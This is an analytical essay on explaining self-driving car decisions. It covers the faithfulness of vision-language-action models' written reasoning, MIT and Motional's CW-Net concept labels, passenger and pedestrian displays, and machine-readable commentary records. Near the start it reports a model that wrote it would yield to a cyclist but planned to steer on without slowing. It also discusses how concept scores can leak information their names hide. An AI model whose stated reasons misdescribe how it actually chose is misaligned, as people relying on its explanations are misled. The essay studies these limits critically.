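*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. In 200 examples from the Alpamayo model family, reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The paper's strict definition of faithfulness requires every influence on the action to pass through the written steps. Under this definition, if someone overwrote "keep lane" with "turn right",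 the car would have to plan a right turn, whatever the images showed.

It is unclear whether a developer should want this. If the text wrongly described a blocked road as clear, a car that met the definition would drive at the obstacle. Letting the images overrule the text would be safer in that case, but the text would no longer fully explain the decision. The explanation would also be incomplete if an override layer stopped the car.

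Because the strict definition is hard to train for, Foutter and colleagues rewarded a weaker property. They trained a second model to check five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the trajectory matches the stated action. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of outputs passed overall, compared with 43% after training for accurate trajectories alone. The average trajectory error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still compute its action without using the text.

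They also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. With so few scenes, the difference is between about five successes and three. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then planned to steer without slowing down.

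## Labelling a planner's decisions with named concepts

A driving model can write a sensible reason that has no effect on its trajectory. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this. Developers choose a short list of concepts that people understand, such as "close to a cyclist", and train part of the network to give each one a score. The rest of the network receives only those scores. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* proposed using such a bottleneck to predict and explain a car's control commands.

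*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which MIT and the company Motional built and tested on a real car. *Nature* published the paper on 2 September 2026, almost two years after the release of a preprint with the same title (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024). Both versions report the same three road tests, but their studies with people differ.

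### The original planner

Motional's planner is a modified version of the one that Phan-Minh and colleagues trained. It uses the perception system's list of objects, the map and the route. A generator produces 143 candidate trajectories along the route, all with as little jerk as possible. A network already trained to predict road users' movements adds three more, for a total of 146. The same network condenses the scene into a list of numbers, h.

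An encoder combines h with each candidate trajectory to produce another list of numbers, z_i. The final scoring layer, R, turns that list into a single reward:

r_i = R(z_i)

The car follows the candidate with the highest reward. Motional trained the planner by inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of expert human driving, so human-like candidates get high rewards. If the woman at the kerb is on the perception system's list, z_i may well contain information about her, but no entry in z_i has a name.

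### What CW-Net changes

Kenny and colleagues removed the scoring layer and put two small networks in its place. A concept classifier, C, turns z_i into one score per concept. A new scoring layer, R′, turns those scores into a reward:

r′_i = R′(C(z_i))

The dashboard shows the concept scores for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

The researchers trained CW-Net on two datasets with different lists of concepts. The smaller, with 500,000 scenarios, had eight concepts: turning left, turning right, going straight, stopped, slow, at an intersection, approaching a stopped vehicle, and within 3 metres of another vehicle. The larger, with 3 million scenarios, had ten, including pedestrians, cyclists, stop signs, traffic lights and pickup zones.

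The researchers trained only C and R′ and froze everything that produces z_i, so the network's internal representation of the scene did not change. They trained C to assign the right concepts to each scenario, and C and R′ together to pick the trajectory that the original planner had picked, giving the two goals equal weight. A developer can therefore add CW-Net to a finished planner without retraining the planner from scratch, but the method needs the planner's original training data, with concept labels for every example.

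R′ receives only C's output, so any information about the woman that affects the choice of trajectory has to pass through the concept scores. Kenny and colleagues therefore call the labels "causally faithful". This is an advantage over written reasons like ORION's.

Kenny and colleagues also built a simpler version that keeps the original scoring layer and runs the classifier beside it, so the labels don't influence the driving. They acknowledge that this version may be less faithful, but they used it in one of the three road tests.

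### Three misleading stops

The tests took place on a closed course or private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher in the car. The researchers planned only the outline of each day's driving and did not stage the surprising stops. The driver said aloud what he or she thought the car was doing, both before and after considering the labels.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car set off.

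This is decent evidence that the parked cars were holding the car back, although moving the car also changed its starting position. The result provides no evidence that the label was part of the decision, because this test used the simpler version. The preprint reports this in a footnote and the published paper in its methods section, so a reader of the main results could easily miss it.

At another spot, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in the score. In the published paper, the distance between the two runs' curves is 7.37 for the label scores and 1.6 for the speeds, compared with an average of over 200 for random events. The preprint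 gave 1.12 for the label scores.

Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause of the braking but didn't establish that the stopped-vehicle score was the cause. Something else at that location could have raised the score and stopped the car through other concepts. Kenny and colleagues also found that the car tended to slow whenever this score went above 0.5, which makes their explanation more likely. Even so, the label doesn't explain why the planner treated an empty stretch of road like one with a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues concede in the preprint that CW-Net can match a scene to a type of training scenario but can't explain the match.

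In the most revealing test, the driver approached a cyclist, switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe, and let the car continue. The car stopped every time in the first round of tests, which would have looked to an observer like a response to the cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

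The researchers later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but Motional had not configured this planner to take in information about cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, so the driver had been right to be more careful. The override layer had braked because a collision was imminent.

The driver saw only a low percentage, and finding the configuration fault took a separate analysis of the software, although MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* credits the labels with revealing both the fault and the unsafe trajectories. In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues suggested that a low score could also have come from too few cyclists in the training data, or from a failure of their method of compensating for rare scenarios. The dashboard would look the same for all three faults, though each would need a different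 repair.

### Driving performance and label accuracy

The researchers compared CW-Net with the original planner on nuPlan, a large public benchmark that replays recorded traffic in simulation. The published paper reports a difference of less than 1% on every measure of driving. Adding the bottleneck therefore had almost no effect on driving performance.

But the planner it matched had clear weaknesses. When following a lane or slowing from high speed, the original planner covered over 93% of the distance a human driver did and avoided collisions in over 90% of cases. When it started from a standstill, those figures fell to 74% and 81%. Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and co-authored the *Nature* paper, explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the company used an earlier, experimental version of its planner with "notable gaps" that CW-Net could help to explain.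 The results therefore do not measure the software in Motional's current cars.

The labels were often wrong. Both the preprint and the published paper report average accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77% on scenarios that the researchers had held back from training. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. If 100 out of 1,000 scenes had a pedestrian close to the car, a classifier with this precision and recall would flag 77 of them, along with about 258 scenes in which no pedestrian was close.

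Scores varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. The published paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. "Slow" scored 0.82, while "close to cyclist" scored almost zero. The labels for pedestrians and nearby vehicles had high recall but poor precision, so false alarms were common. MIT News writes that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but the paper's figures don't seem to support this.

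Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate labels can be especially useful. If the frozen part of the planner doesn't distinguish red lights from green ones, the classifier can't either, and its errors may reveal why the car drives through red lights. The cyclist test fits this argument, because the planner had no cyclist information for the classifier to use.

The argument is weaker for false alarms. If the dashboard shows a pedestrian where there isn't one, either the planner has misidentified something as a pedestrian or the small classifier has made its own mistake. An engineer could investigate further, but a driver with only a second or two to respond can't. The driver may also soon stop paying attention to a label that is usually a false alarm.

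The researchers expect the problem to shrink in more advanced planners, because better-trained networks tend to separate concepts more clearly without being explicitly trained to. This is plausible, but they tested only one planner.

### Do the labels help people predict the car?

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 people, using re-creations of the three stops. One group received CW-Net's explanation and the other a generic one. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Those given CW-Net's explanation agreed less, with an average rating of 3.37 compared with 5.46 for the other group. The study didn't test whether people could predict what the car would do next.

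The published paper reports two different studies, which include predictions. In one, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the same three stops. They rated two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed. Then they watched the recordings again with CW-Net's labels and answered the same questions.

Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts improved their choice of reason. Participants counted as improving if they switched to the right reason, became more confident in it, or became less confident in the wrong one. People whose explanations improved also tended to make better predictions.

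This study had no comparison group that watched each recording twice without labels, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing. Participants also had only two reasons to consider, and a label such as "close to another vehicle" points strongly to one of them.

In the larger study, Kenny and colleagues recruited 100 people and kept 99 after attention checks. Of these, 51 watched videos with concept labels, and a comparison group of 48 watched them with the car's speed and steering instead. Each person saw six surprising scenes and six ordinary ones. After every scene the screen went blank, and they answered six yes-or-no questions about what the car was perceiving, why it was behaving as it did, and what it would do if something changed.

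The table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the group with labels did better.

| Subject of the question | Surprising scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| What the car was taking in | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why it behaved as it did | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do if something changed | 0.61 | −0.14 |

For predictions in surprising scenes, a difference of 0.61 means that the average person with labels would do better than roughly 73% of people without them. This improvement is worthwhile but smaller than the one in reading what the car was taking in, where some answers may have been close to what the on-screen labels already showed.

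People with labels were noticeably worse at explaining ordinary driving, though the researchers conclude that the harm was not significant. Based on the group sizes, the difference of −0.51 has a p-value of about 0.01, which would usually count as significant but did not after the standard correction for multiple comparisons. The result is still too close to significance to dismiss. A list of concept scores might lead people to look for a special reason when a car is just following the road.

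Another weakness of the videos is that they show a human driving. The researchers recorded them on public roads in Las Vegas, where they considered the experimental planner too risky to use, so a safety driver drove by hand while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers then picked out moments when the human driving resembled the planner's surprising behaviour, such as waiting beside parked vehicles. CW-Net's labels therefore can't have caused any of the driving that participants were asked to explain. The study shows that people can use labels to reach the answers the researchers had in mind, but it doesn't show whether those labels are faithful.

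Neither version tested whether a driver who understood the labels could take over in time. The project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and says drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The percentages also mean different things for different concepts. For the Las Vegas videos, the researchers treated "approaching stopped vehicle" as active above 0.5 but "close to another vehicle" only above 0.94. If both showed 80%, a driver would need to know that only the first counted as active.

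### How faithful are the labels?

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test he describes later in the same article is a counterexample, because the override layer braked the car and no concept was involved. CW-Net explains the planner's choice of trajectory, so its labels can be faithful to the planner without explaining what the car did. The driver could see that something didn't fit, but not that a backup system was braking the car. If the override layer had reported its interventions, the driver could have found out at the first stop.

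A low pedestrian score also can't distinguish an empty pavement from one where perception has missed the woman because a van hides her.

CW-Net is also limited to concepts chosen in advance, and neither list includes a wheeled bin, a child, or the hidden space behind a van. If the original planner slows down near bins, CW-Net can reproduce that behaviour only by changing the scores of listed concepts. The dashboard might then show "close to another vehicle" when the car is near a bin. That label would have affected the decision, as the researchers claim, but it would mislead a passenger about what the car responds to.

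Some of the concepts, such as "stopped", "slow" and "turning left", describe what the car is doing rather than why it is doing it. They are presumably very useful for choosing between trajectories, so a scoring layer could rely heavily on them and only slightly on concepts about pedestrians or other vehicles. The driver would learn little from being told that the car slowed because of the concept "slow", which has the best reported accuracy. Kenny and colleagues concentrated on the four concepts that relate to other road users and are easy to test, so their results don't establish how much the rest contribute.

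### Extra information in the scores

A concept's score can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen because the scores aren't limited to yes or no. In the paper's definition, R′ receives C's raw scores, which can be any number, while the driver sees them converted to percentages.

Suppose the raw score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is −6 if the car keeps its speed past the woman and −5 if it slows. The dashboard would show these scores as about 0.2% and 0.7%, and a driver would conclude from either that the planner had found no stopped vehicle. But if R′ adds 2 points of reward for each unit of the raw score, slowing gains 2 points over keeping speed, which could be enough to make the planner slow the car. The difference between the raw scores might come entirely from the woman at the kerb, in which case she would have affected the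 decision through a concept that has nothing to do with her.

Leaking can improve C's training score. C is trained both to assign the right concepts and to help R′ copy the original planner, so passing on any detail in z_i that makes the copy more exact can improve its training score, whichever concept score the detail ends up in.

CW-Net probably uses some extra information of this kind. If C passed on only which of the eight concepts applied, there would be 48 possible combinations: three directions, two speeds, and yes or no for each of the other three concepts. The planner has to rank 146 candidates, so many of them would tie. If some concepts describe only the present scene, such as whether the car is at an intersection, they would be the same for every candidate and couldn't help rank them. But CW-Net drives almost exactly as well as the original, so finer differences in the scores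 probably determine much of its ranking.

Those differences may be harmless, since a higher score for "close to another vehicle" could just mean that the vehicle is closer. But they could also carry information about bins, shadows or anything else in z_i. Likewise, a score below 1% in the cyclist test would not by itself prove that a planner was ignoring cyclists. The later analysis proved it by showing that the planner had no cyclist inputs.

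Two experiments would help measure the leakage. An engineer could round every score to yes or no before it reaches R′ and see how much worse the car drives. If it drove about as well, the names would account for most of the decision. The engineer could also overwrite a single score, for example by setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero in the cone test and checking whether the car still stopped. This would be the concept version of a deletion test, and it would have settled the question that removing the cone left open. None of the three road tests included either experiment.

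CW-Net's main version comes close to meeting Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness for the planner's choices. That is not quite enough because, with leakage, the scores can fully cause a decision while their names describe it incompletely or misleadingly.

### Which planner do the labels explain?

R′ learned to copy the original planner's choices, but two planners can choose the same trajectory for different reasons. The original planner might have slowed because of an unnamed pattern in z_i, while CW-Net might reproduce that decision through the concept "approaching stopped vehicle". The label would then describe CW-Net's decision and not the original's. The close match on nuPlan doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the planners drive about equally well overall, not that they choose each trajectory for the same reasons.

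This matters if the company keeps the original planner in charge and displays CW-Net's labels alongside it, or uses CW-Net after a crash to explain what the original planner did. It doesn't matter if CW-Net drives the car, because CW-Net is then the planner people want to know about. An investigator would need to know which of the two was choosing the trajectories at the time.

Kenny and colleagues expect the method to work in end-to-end models and in models that produce both language and driving actions. End-to-end models would be harder, because they can respond to things that never appear on an object list. More of the information they use would have to fit into a few named scores, be lost, or leak. The researchers suggest extending CW-Net to a larger set of concepts, perhaps by letting software discover them without human labels. That could reduce leakage, but someone would still have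 to work out what each discovered concept meant and name it.

The researchers have released the study videos and most of the data behind their graphs, so people outside the two organisations can examine much of the evidence about drivers' understanding. Motional has withheld the model's internal numbers as intellectual property. Without them, outsiders cannot round the scores, overwrite one, or find out how much each concept contributes to the car's decisions.

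## Displays for passengers and signals for people on the street

Kenny and colleagues' concept labels appeared on the dashboard of an experimental car. A robotaxi passenger usually sees something simpler, a drawing of the street that shows the car in the middle, the road users around it and the route ahead. Designers call this a world in miniature. Schneider built a version inspired by the screens in Tesla's and Waymo's cars to test ways of explaining a car's behavior to first-time passengers (*Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, 2025).

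### What the passenger's screen leaves out

If the screen shows the woman at the kerb, the passenger learns that the perception system has detected her, but not how heavily the planner weighs the risk to her. In the invented cost example, cars with risk weights of 500 and 700 would show her in the same place, but only the second would slow down. A line showing the planned path would help the passenger predict the car's movement over the next few seconds, but it wouldn't show whether the car was slowing for the woman, the van or a speed limit.

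A display of detected objects can be dangerously misleading when it shows something the planner has no information about. In Motional's road tests, such a display would have shown a cyclist directly ahead and reassured everyone on board, although the planner received no information about cyclists.

Designers also decide which detected objects to draw. They may leave out bins to keep the picture simple, so a passenger can't tell whether the system failed to detect a bin or the designers left it out.

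A screen could come closer to showing priorities by highlighting the objects that affect how the car drives. The software could run a deletion test on each object in the list and highlight those whose removal changed the trajectory. With 20 objects, this would take 20 extra runs of the planner for every decision. It would also miss cases in which either of two objects alone would have slowed the car, because removing one would leave the other. An end-to-end model would need a different method.

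### Comfort, trust and correct prediction

Researchers evaluate displays by several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Comfort is how a passenger feels during the ride, and trust is her willingness to rely on the car. Her prediction is correct if the car does what she expected, which researchers can check only by asking her beforehand what the car will do and comparing her answers with what happens.

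Suppose a car slows in seven of ten street scenes. A passenger who trusts it completely expects it to slow in all ten and is right seven times. A warier passenger who has noticed that it doesn't slow for half-hidden people might be right nine times. A display that persuaded the second passenger to trust the car completely would make her predictions worse.

*Information vs situation* (2025), a study from Uppsala University, measured comfort and trust. It recruited 206 licensed drivers online and showed them still images of two drives with a written narration. In the first, on a highway, another car cut in dangerously. In the second, on a suburban street, the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. Half the participants saw a basic interface with navigation and speed, and the other half saw all the data the car was processing and the action it recommended.

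Participants with the detailed interface gave slightly higher ratings. On the highway, the effect on average trust was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means that everyone in one group rated higher than everyone in the other. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the detailed interface would have the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The interface's largest effect on comfort, 0.28, came when the car slowed near the hidden school. The type of road had larger effects on comfort, 0.61 and 0.75, in comparisons between people on the highway and people in the suburbs.

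The study also asked people what they would do in each scene, from taking over the driving to checking their phone. The detailed interface significantly changed how much control they would leave to the car in only one of the six scenes. People who trusted the car more would generally leave more of the driving to it, but the extra trust that came with the detailed interface was mostly too small to change what they would let the car do. Because the study did not test their predictions, it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

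Schneider left trust out of his research because trust depends on repeated use and he was studying first rides. In his first experiment, 22 people each tried five kinds of display in a virtual-reality car, plus a ride with none. In each ride, the car encountered a construction site, a dog running into the road and two oncoming cars that were overtaking. The table gives the average ratings. For overall experience, a score above 0.8 counts as positive.

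| Display | Overall experience | Felt in control (1–5) | Understood why the car acted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.09 | 3.55 |
| Coloured lights | 1.34 | 2.23 | 3.50 |
| Sounds | 0.42 | 1.64 | 3.23 |
| World in miniature | 1.38 | 1.91 | 3.23 |
| Text | 0.22 | 1.41 | 3.68 |
| Seat vibration | 0.32 | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The world-in-miniature display produced the best experience, but people did not feel that they understood the car any better with it than with no display. Only vibration changed their understanding significantly, making it worse. Seven people said they kept comparing the picture with the street and found it reassuring to see what the car had detected. Six wanted the display to show what the car would do next.

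In another experiment, Schneider used sound, light and graphics to make one recorded drive seem faster or slower. People who chose the version that felt slower reported feeling safer and more in control, although the car's speed was the same.

### What to show, and how much

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, studied passengers riding in actual vehicles on real roads. Mixed-reality graphics showed the passengers what the car had perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. According to Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, the study used a "wizard", an experimenter who stands in for part of the automation.

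Showing passengers what the car perceived improved their ratings of usability, trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even when the display did not explain why the car behaved as it did. This means passengers can be satisfied with a display that leaves out the car's priorities, so their satisfaction gives companies little reason to reveal those priorities.

Situation awareness has three parts: knowing what the car is doing, why, and what it would do if the scene changed. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that the first two may matter more to users, who are mainly concerned with the scene in front of them. That may be true of a passenger who only wants a calm ride, but someone deciding whether to rely on the car needs the third, because she has to judge how it will handle scenes she hasn't seen yet.

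Adding information to a message can also make driving safer but less pleasant. *Information vs situation* describes a driving-simulator study by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which a car announced its automatic braking in advance. Messages that only described the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Messages with both the action and the reason produced the safest driving but more negative feelings, so a company that chose messages by customer preference would have rejected the safest option.

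In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang found in a simulator study with 39 drivers that they preferred more information but might respond more slowly to hazards when they received it. Slower responses are a serious drawback in a car that may ask its driver to take over, but they matter much less in a robotaxi whose passenger has no controls.

People also differ in how much information they want. Before their online study, the Uppsala researchers ran a design workshop whose participants produced two interfaces. One was a plain navigation screen for people who wanted to hear from the car only in an emergency. The other showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next, which supporters of this design considered essential to trusting the car. Some participants thought a screen with an adjustable level of detail would be ideal.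 This seems sensible for passengers, but the default setting would matter, because someone who doesn't know what the simple screen omits has no reason to change the setting.

### When to explain, and in which form

Passengers seem to want explanations mainly when something risky or surprising happens. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected explanations for 1,103 driving clips and ratings of how much each clip needed one. According to a summary by Atakishiyev and colleagues, people favoured explanations in emergencies and near-crashes. Kim and colleagues propose using the estimated probability of a traffic hazard to decide when to show the display, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed.

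This scheme is weak because the car's own risk estimate would control the display. If the software underestimates the danger to the woman at the kerb, the car won't slow down or display an explanation, so the passenger gets no warning when she most needs one. A constant display would at least let the passenger notice if the woman was missing from it.

Explanations during danger may also lower trust. *Information vs situation* describes another study, by Ha and colleagues (2020), in which people who saw the situation as very risky trusted the car most with no explanation and least with explanations that attributed its behaviour to a cause. The pattern reversed in situations that seemed less risky. Lower trust may be justified if the explanation makes a passenger aware of a danger she had overlooked.

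Drivers prefer to hear an explanation just before the car acts rather than afterwards, according to research by Haspiel and colleagues that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite. For passengers, a later explanation can still be useful. In his second experiment, Schneider showed 40 people a recorded drive of nearly nine minutes through Stuttgart. Half of them saw lights, text and graphics on the windscreen that marked relevant objects in white, orange or red, according to how much each object mattered to the drive at that moment. The other half saw only the drive. Both groups then used a phone app that replayed the main events and explained them.

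On a seven-point scale for understanding and ease of use, the group with live explanations averaged 5.82 and the group without them averaged 5.15, a barely significant difference. The second group's average rose to 5.93 after it used the app. Live explanations also raised the feeling of control from 2.70 to 3.70, although neither group could control anything. They had no significant effect on how safe people felt, perhaps because everyone was in a stationary simulator.

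In interviews, 12 of the 20 people given live explanations said the car was slow to detect situations, compared with 2 of the 20 without them. Those 12 were reacting to the timing of graphics that the researchers had added to a recording. A passenger in a real car could also mistakenly think the car was slow if the screen lagged behind the planner.

In the virtual-reality experiment, people mostly favoured lights or the world in miniature when the car had time to react, and sounds or lights when it had to react suddenly. Ten of the 22 participants still found the sounds annoying. Six said the text took too long to read, and four said the vibration made them feel they had to act when they could do nothing.

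Augmented reality places graphics over the passenger's view of the street, so the passenger doesn't have to compare a screen with the world outside. But it can also remove things from view. Jansen, Britten and Colley (2026) built an open-source tool that can add, remove or alter objects in a passenger's view while the car is moving, and tried it on the road with nine expert users. Hiding a cluttered pavement might make a ride more pleasant, but it would also hide pedestrians from the only person on board who might notice that the car had failed to detect them.

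A spoken or written dialogue would let passengers ask about whatever puzzled them. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested this on five street scenes with LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about images. Its answers to ordinary questions seemed correct, but it failed on questions with a false premise, such as why the car is turning left when it is turning right. Passengers who have misread the scene are likely to ask such questions, and a wrong answer would confirm their mistake.

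### When the car itself is mistaken

In most of these experiments, the displays showed the scene correctly. In his fourth experiment, Schneider studied what happens when a car makes a harmless mistake and explains it. He tested 113 people online with a recorded drive and eight more in a real car with a hidden human driver. In one situation, the interface announced a delay. Anyone who asked for more information saw a picture with a parked car highlighted and an explanation that the sensors had detected the end of a traffic jam.

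Online participants said they would want to take over in 72% of the failures and 22% of the normal situations. Being able to ask for more information made them feel more in control but did not change how often they wanted to take over during a failure (71% for those who could ask, 73% for those who couldn't).

The extra information only repeated the car's mistake in more detail. Schneider calls this an information dilemma, because an honest display also reveals that the car hasn't detected its mistake. He treats the loss of confidence as a problem for the passenger's experience. But the display did inform the passenger. She learned that the software had mistaken a parked car for a traffic jam, which would help her predict what it would do at the next parked car.

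People who could ask questions did so in 46% of the failures and 26% of the normal situations. Schneider suggests that a car could use a rise in questions as a sign that something has gone wrong. This would give passengers a way to correct the software, but questions could also rise just because a correct manoeuvre was hard to understand.

A display can also give a wrong reason for a correct action. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) compared accurate explanations with two kinds of error. When the car braked for a pedestrian, some participants saw and heard that it was braking for a cyclist, while others saw and heard that it was merging right because of a cyclist. A passenger can catch the second error by noticing that the car isn't merging. She can catch the first only if she is watching the road, and even then she can't tell whether the car's perception system misclassified the pedestrian or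 only the explanation was wrong. *When2Talk* (2026) reviews this research and lists correctness among the factors that have affected how people evaluate explanations. It also notes that communicating uncertainty can help people judge a system's abilities more accurately.

Some evidence suggests that displays can improve understanding as well as comfort. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) concludes that well-designed explanations helped drivers assess the car's behaviour accurately in unexpected situations, which led to higher trust. That trust has a better basis than trust gained by making the same drive feel slower. But *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) points out that explanations have not always increased trust, so a company can't assume that explaining more will make passengers trust the car.

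### Telling a pedestrian that the car has detected her

The woman at the kerb sees none of these screens. An external display is meant to give her some of the information she would get from a human driver's gaze. Waymo's cars have one on the roof. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, it shows people in front that the car is yielding to pedestrians, and shows drivers behind why the car has stopped. The rear signal is useful because an impatient driver who can't see the pedestrian may try to overtake.

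An external display can report what the car has perceived ("Pedestrian detected") or what its planner has decided ("Stopping"). It can also give an instruction, such as "Walk", but that implies that the whole road is safe, which the car can't guarantee. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that pedestrians can take Waymo's signal to mean that the car won't drive while they cross, which is a promise about the next several seconds. Waymo's failures at school buses, where cars stopped and then drove on, show that a stopped car can change its plan.

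A light that comes on whenever the car detects an object would be the easiest signal to misread. In Tempe, such a light would have come on more than three seconds before the software first predicted that the woman would be in the car's path.

### Several pedestrians, wrong signals and people who can't see them

A single light can't show whom it is for. Suppose four people are waiting to cross and the software detects each of them with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it detects all four is about 81%. In nearly one case in five, someone would see a light that is on only because the car detected other people. The risk is higher for children, since the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed them much more often than adults. A child standing beside a parent could see a signal that is on only because the car detected the parent.

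Designers could use lights that point toward each detected person. In Schneider's virtual car, 12 of the 22 participants said lights distinguishing left, right and ahead worked well. But passengers see these lights from a fixed seat, while pedestrians see a car from many angles, and two people standing close together would still share a light. Augmented-reality glasses could show each pedestrian a personal signal, but would exclude everyone who doesn't wear them.

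A signal that the car is stopping avoids part of this problem, because a car that stops before the crossing protects everyone in front of it, including people it never detected. But the stopped car doesn't protect them from traffic in the next lane. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles did too.

A light that comes on by mistake is more dangerous than one that fails to come on, because the woman may step in front of a moving car rather than wait a few seconds longer than necessary. Trials with cyclists suggest that people may also come to depend too much on such signals. Hou and colleagues (2020) designed several interfaces between self-driving cars and cyclists and tested them in virtual reality. *Information vs situation* reports that the interfaces could make riders more confident when merging between lanes, but that over-reliance could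 put them at risk.

Over-reliance can cancel out an improvement in a signal's accuracy. Suppose a light is wrong once in 1,000 crossings, and one time in ten a pedestrian relies on it without checking the car. She is then exposed to an unchecked error once in 10,000 crossings. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 5,000 and she stops checking altogether, she is exposed once in 5,000 crossings, which is twice as often. A test of the light's accuracy would show only the improvement, so a trial also has to measure whether people keep checking the car.

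Relying on the light could also affect how people treat cars without one. Someone used to a "detected" light may assume that an unlit car hasn't detected her, and wait even though its human driver has already stopped.

Some people can't see the light, including blind pedestrians, anyone facing a low sun and a child whose view is blocked by a parked van. The car could play a sound instead, but everyone nearby would hear it, and at a busy junction a blind pedestrian might not know which car it came from. Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that no single type of interface can serve everyone. They mention braille and gesture controls for passengers with disabilities, but these only help people inside the car. Pedestrians can't be expected to carry a device for each company's fleet, so a car still has to drive safely around people who have received no signal.

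### Are braking and position enough?

There is a good case for leaving external displays off the car. The car protects pedestrians by slowing down, and everyone in front of it can already see that without learning a new symbol. A fault in a display also can't make the car look as if it is slowing. If people find the car hard to read, its developers could make it brake earlier, stop further from the crossing and stay away from the kerb when it isn't going to stop.

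One argument for an external light is that it could show the decision to stop as soon as the planner made it, while braking is hard to see at first. Suppose a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour is 25 metres from a pedestrian and starts braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, just enough to stop in front of her. After half a second, it is only about 30 centimetres behind where it would have been without braking, a difference she would struggle to see from the front. After a full second, the difference is still only 1.2 metres, and the car is 15 metres away.

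That head start helps little if the signal might be wrong, because the pedestrian would still have to wait and check that the car was slowing. The light would barely change when careful pedestrians cross, but careless ones would cross sooner and take the risk. Earlier and firmer braking gives pedestrians more reliable evidence, although it delays the passengers and may annoy drivers behind.

The case for a display is stronger once the car has stopped, because a pedestrian can't tell by watching a stationary car how long it will wait. It may be yielding to her, or waiting for a gap in traffic or for help from a remote assistant. A light could show that the car will stay where it is. To be reliable, the light would have to be linked to the car's controls, so that the software couldn't drive off until the light had gone out and people had had time to react. Even then, the light would show only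 what this car was about to do, not how much weight its software gives to pedestrians.

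## Disclosure to regulators, investigators and the public

Regulators and investigators need evidence they can keep and compare, which a light on a car's roof that signals to one pedestrian for a few seconds does not provide. The public needs a general account of what a company's cars prioritize. Companies can supply records of what the software computed on particular drives and publish statements of how they intend it to behave.

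### Digital commentary driving

Police drivers in Britain train by saying aloud, as they drive, what hazards they notice, what they expect to happen next and what they plan to do. An instructor can then check whether they have picked out the right things. *A review of CAV safety benchmarking* (Reed, Balcombe and colleagues, 2021), a report for BSI, the British Standards Institution, proposed an equivalent for self-driving cars called digital commentary driving. Each car would produce a continuous, machine-readable record of what its software has perceived, what it has decided and how the car has responded, in a format that would be the same for every company.

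The table shows some of the proposed fields, with invented entries for the woman at the kerb.

| Stage | What the car reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Each object's type and distance, and when the software detected and classified it, with confidence levels | Pedestrian, 24 metres, detected 1.8 seconds ago, 93% |
| Perception | How each object is likely to move | Stays put 95%, steps out 5% |
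| Decision | How the software ranked its goals | Lower collision risk before arrival time |
| Decision | How far each object counts as a hazard | Pedestrian high, van medium, bin low |
| Reaction | Planned path and target speed | Half a metre away from the kerb, 25 km/h |
| Feedback | Road rules broken, and the closest approach to each object | None; passed her at 1.6 metres |

Other fields cover the car's location, its software version, the state of its sensors and whether it is near the edge of its operational design domain.

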